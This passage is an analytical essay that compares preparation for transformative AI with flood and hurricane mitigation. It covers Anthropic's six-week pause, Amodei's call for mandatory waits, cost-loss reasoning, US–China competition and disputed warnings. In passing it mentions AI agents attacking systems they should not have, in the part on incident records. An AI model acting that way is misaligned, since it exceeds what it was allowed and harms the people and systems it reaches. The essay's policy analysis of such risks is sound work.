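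Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company is using the time to move engineers to safety work, train sensitive models on isolated computers and repair security flaws, of which it has fixed more than 18,000 so far. Most of this is mitigation, because it protects the company whether or not anyone sees an attack coming. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. The company says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

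Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of the 6 to 12 months that Amodei had in mind, and it delays the dangerous system only if Anthropic would have built it first. In his September essay, Amodei asked for much more time. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used it to advance *alignment*, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

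NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four proposed uses for the time: more careful operations, alignment research, research on what happens inside models, and better testing. Operations can become more careful within weeks, as Anthropic's repairs suggest. The research probably needs a two-year slowdown rather than a six-week pause.

A mandatory wait would guarantee a minimum warning time. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it to develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. In the example with ten actions, 14 days leaves time for about four of them and 90 days for seven. The wait helps only if people test the model during it and are prepared to act on what they find.

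Californians voted for flood control only after Hurricane Katrina, and some of the preparation for AI that Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 likewise came only after the attack. They had recommended auditors inside AI companies and fast communication channels between governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's, and welcomes American steps towards an incident hotline with China.

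Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks these measures fall far short. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. In terms of the formula, he thinks Anthropic's current approach would leave both *m* and *r* low for such a system, in which case extra time alone would save little.

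### No past record and only one transition

Every benefit-cost ratio for mitigation starts from how often floods or storms of each size occur. Nobody can estimate such frequencies for transformative AI, but planners can use the cost-loss rule to calculate how likely a catastrophe must be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose an AI emergency office costs 50 million dollars a year and would reduce the loss from a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 1 percent, or 10 billion dollars. The office is worth having if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above 0.5 percent, so people who put that chance at 2 percent and at 20 percent can agree to open it.

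But the 1 percent reduction is also a guess. If the office reduced the loss by only 0.01 percent, the yearly chance would have to be above 50 percent. Working backwards therefore helps most with cheap measures whose effects are fairly obvious, such as a staffed hotline, and least with expensive research whose results nobody can predict.

A record of small AI incidents is beginning to form. If companies reported every case in which an agent attacked something it should not have, researchers could see whether test environments were getting safer. They would learn much less about the largest possible disaster, just as people at Camp Mystic could not tell from earlier floods on the Guadalupe how high the river would rise in 2025.

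The 6-to-1 ratio for American mitigation grants is an average over many projects, most of which may never be hit by a large disaster. But the transition to transformative AI may happen only once. Expected savings are still a reasonable guide to a single decision if the decision-maker can survive a bad outcome. When the loss could be unbearable, Stephenson's results support accepting more false alarms.

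A single transition also leaves little chance to learn from mistakes. Hurricane forecasters improved over many seasons, and people along the Meuse had been through the 1993 flood when the river rose again in 1995. AI may instead cause a series of smaller shocks, which would be more like storms. Maharaj has met people who almost hope for a disaster because it might make others take the risks seriously, but doubts it would after watching how the world has responded to climate disasters. Concern about flood protection in New Orleans faded within a few years of Katrina, which supports that doubt.

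### Developers who react to one another

What people build in a hurricane's path does not affect its strength, but AI developers change their plans in response to each other, and some safety work may add to the danger. Maharaj warns that alignment research can also make systems more capable, and that bad actors can use the results of safety tests to improve their own systems. Flood planners face a milder version of this problem, because a levee can push water onto the opposite bank and encourage people to build behind it. They count those effects as costs, which AI funders could also try to do.

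A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Anthropic cited the same kind of collective problem when it dropped its pledge to pause. The hurricane models include only one mayor and one storm, so they provide no guidance on this problem.

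A national slowdown may shrink the American lead over China less than people expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely after American work. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects direct limits on American computing power or automated research to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If Chinese developers can replace American ideas with their own faster than this estimate implies, the United States would lose more of its lead.

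American companies may also break the law if they slow down together, because competitors who agree to produce less can be a cartel. OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to the longer Chinese version of UA.News' article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Amodei wants Congress to let regulators block models that exceed certain capability levels without matching safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but according to UA.News it does not specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

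### Warnings that people dispute

Many Germans underestimated the flood of July 2021, but the rising water proved them wrong within hours. People can dispute a warning about AI for years, and it may take the catastrophe itself to end the dispute. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the case for slowing AI development, but he has a financial interest because fewer new models mean fewer orders for his chips. President Trump is sceptical of the case too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear so that regulation would protect it from competitors.

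Chatham House found that disputes of this kind damaged the response to Covid-19. Governments argued about where the virus came from, experts became political figures, and countries blamed each other, so they never agreed that they faced a shared threat. The response to the financial crisis went better, partly because the crisis hit all the major economies at once and officials understood how it was spreading. An AI accident at one company in one country would be more like the pandemic in this respect.

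People can agree on the trigger before they know who will want to ignore it. Frontier safety policies try to do this, and OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Everyone in a valley can read the same river gauge, but AI developers would need a common way of measuring before a shared trigger could work.

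### Scarce people and preparation that goes out of date

Benefit-cost studies measure effort in dollars, but AI safety may be short of people who can do the work. If training a specialist takes two years, a six-month warning is too short to train more, however large the budget. Cook and Corlouer's model captures part of this by making rushed research less productive.

Anthropic's reassignments show that some skilled people are available at short notice. Dozens of engineers have already moved from improving the models to alignment, security and monitoring, and UA.News reports that the company is transferring more than 100 others. But 100 people working for six weeks is only about 12 person-years. Twelve people who started a year earlier would have put in the same hours and learned more. AI companies' large reserve of talent is a reason to save some effort for crunch time, provided that those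 people have practised safety work before and their employers are willing to move them.

Preparation for AI may also lose its value faster than a strengthened building does. The National Institute of Building Sciences assumed that such a building lasts 75 years. If preparation instead lost a third of its usefulness each year, a benefit-cost ratio of 6 to 1 would fall to about 0.5 to 1 at the same discount rate. Similarly, Amodei believes calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

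Fast ageing matters less if the danger is close. If transformative AI arrives in three years, preparation that loses a third of its value each year will still have about 30 percent left, and it does not need to last 75 years. Some kinds of preparation also age more slowly. A technique for controlling one type of model may be useless for the next, but a secure data centre, a trained emergency team and a legal power to halt training do not depend much on how the models work. Regular exercises can keep plans current. Zhang and colleagues suggest basing them on past incidents and near misses, and there have been both in 2026.
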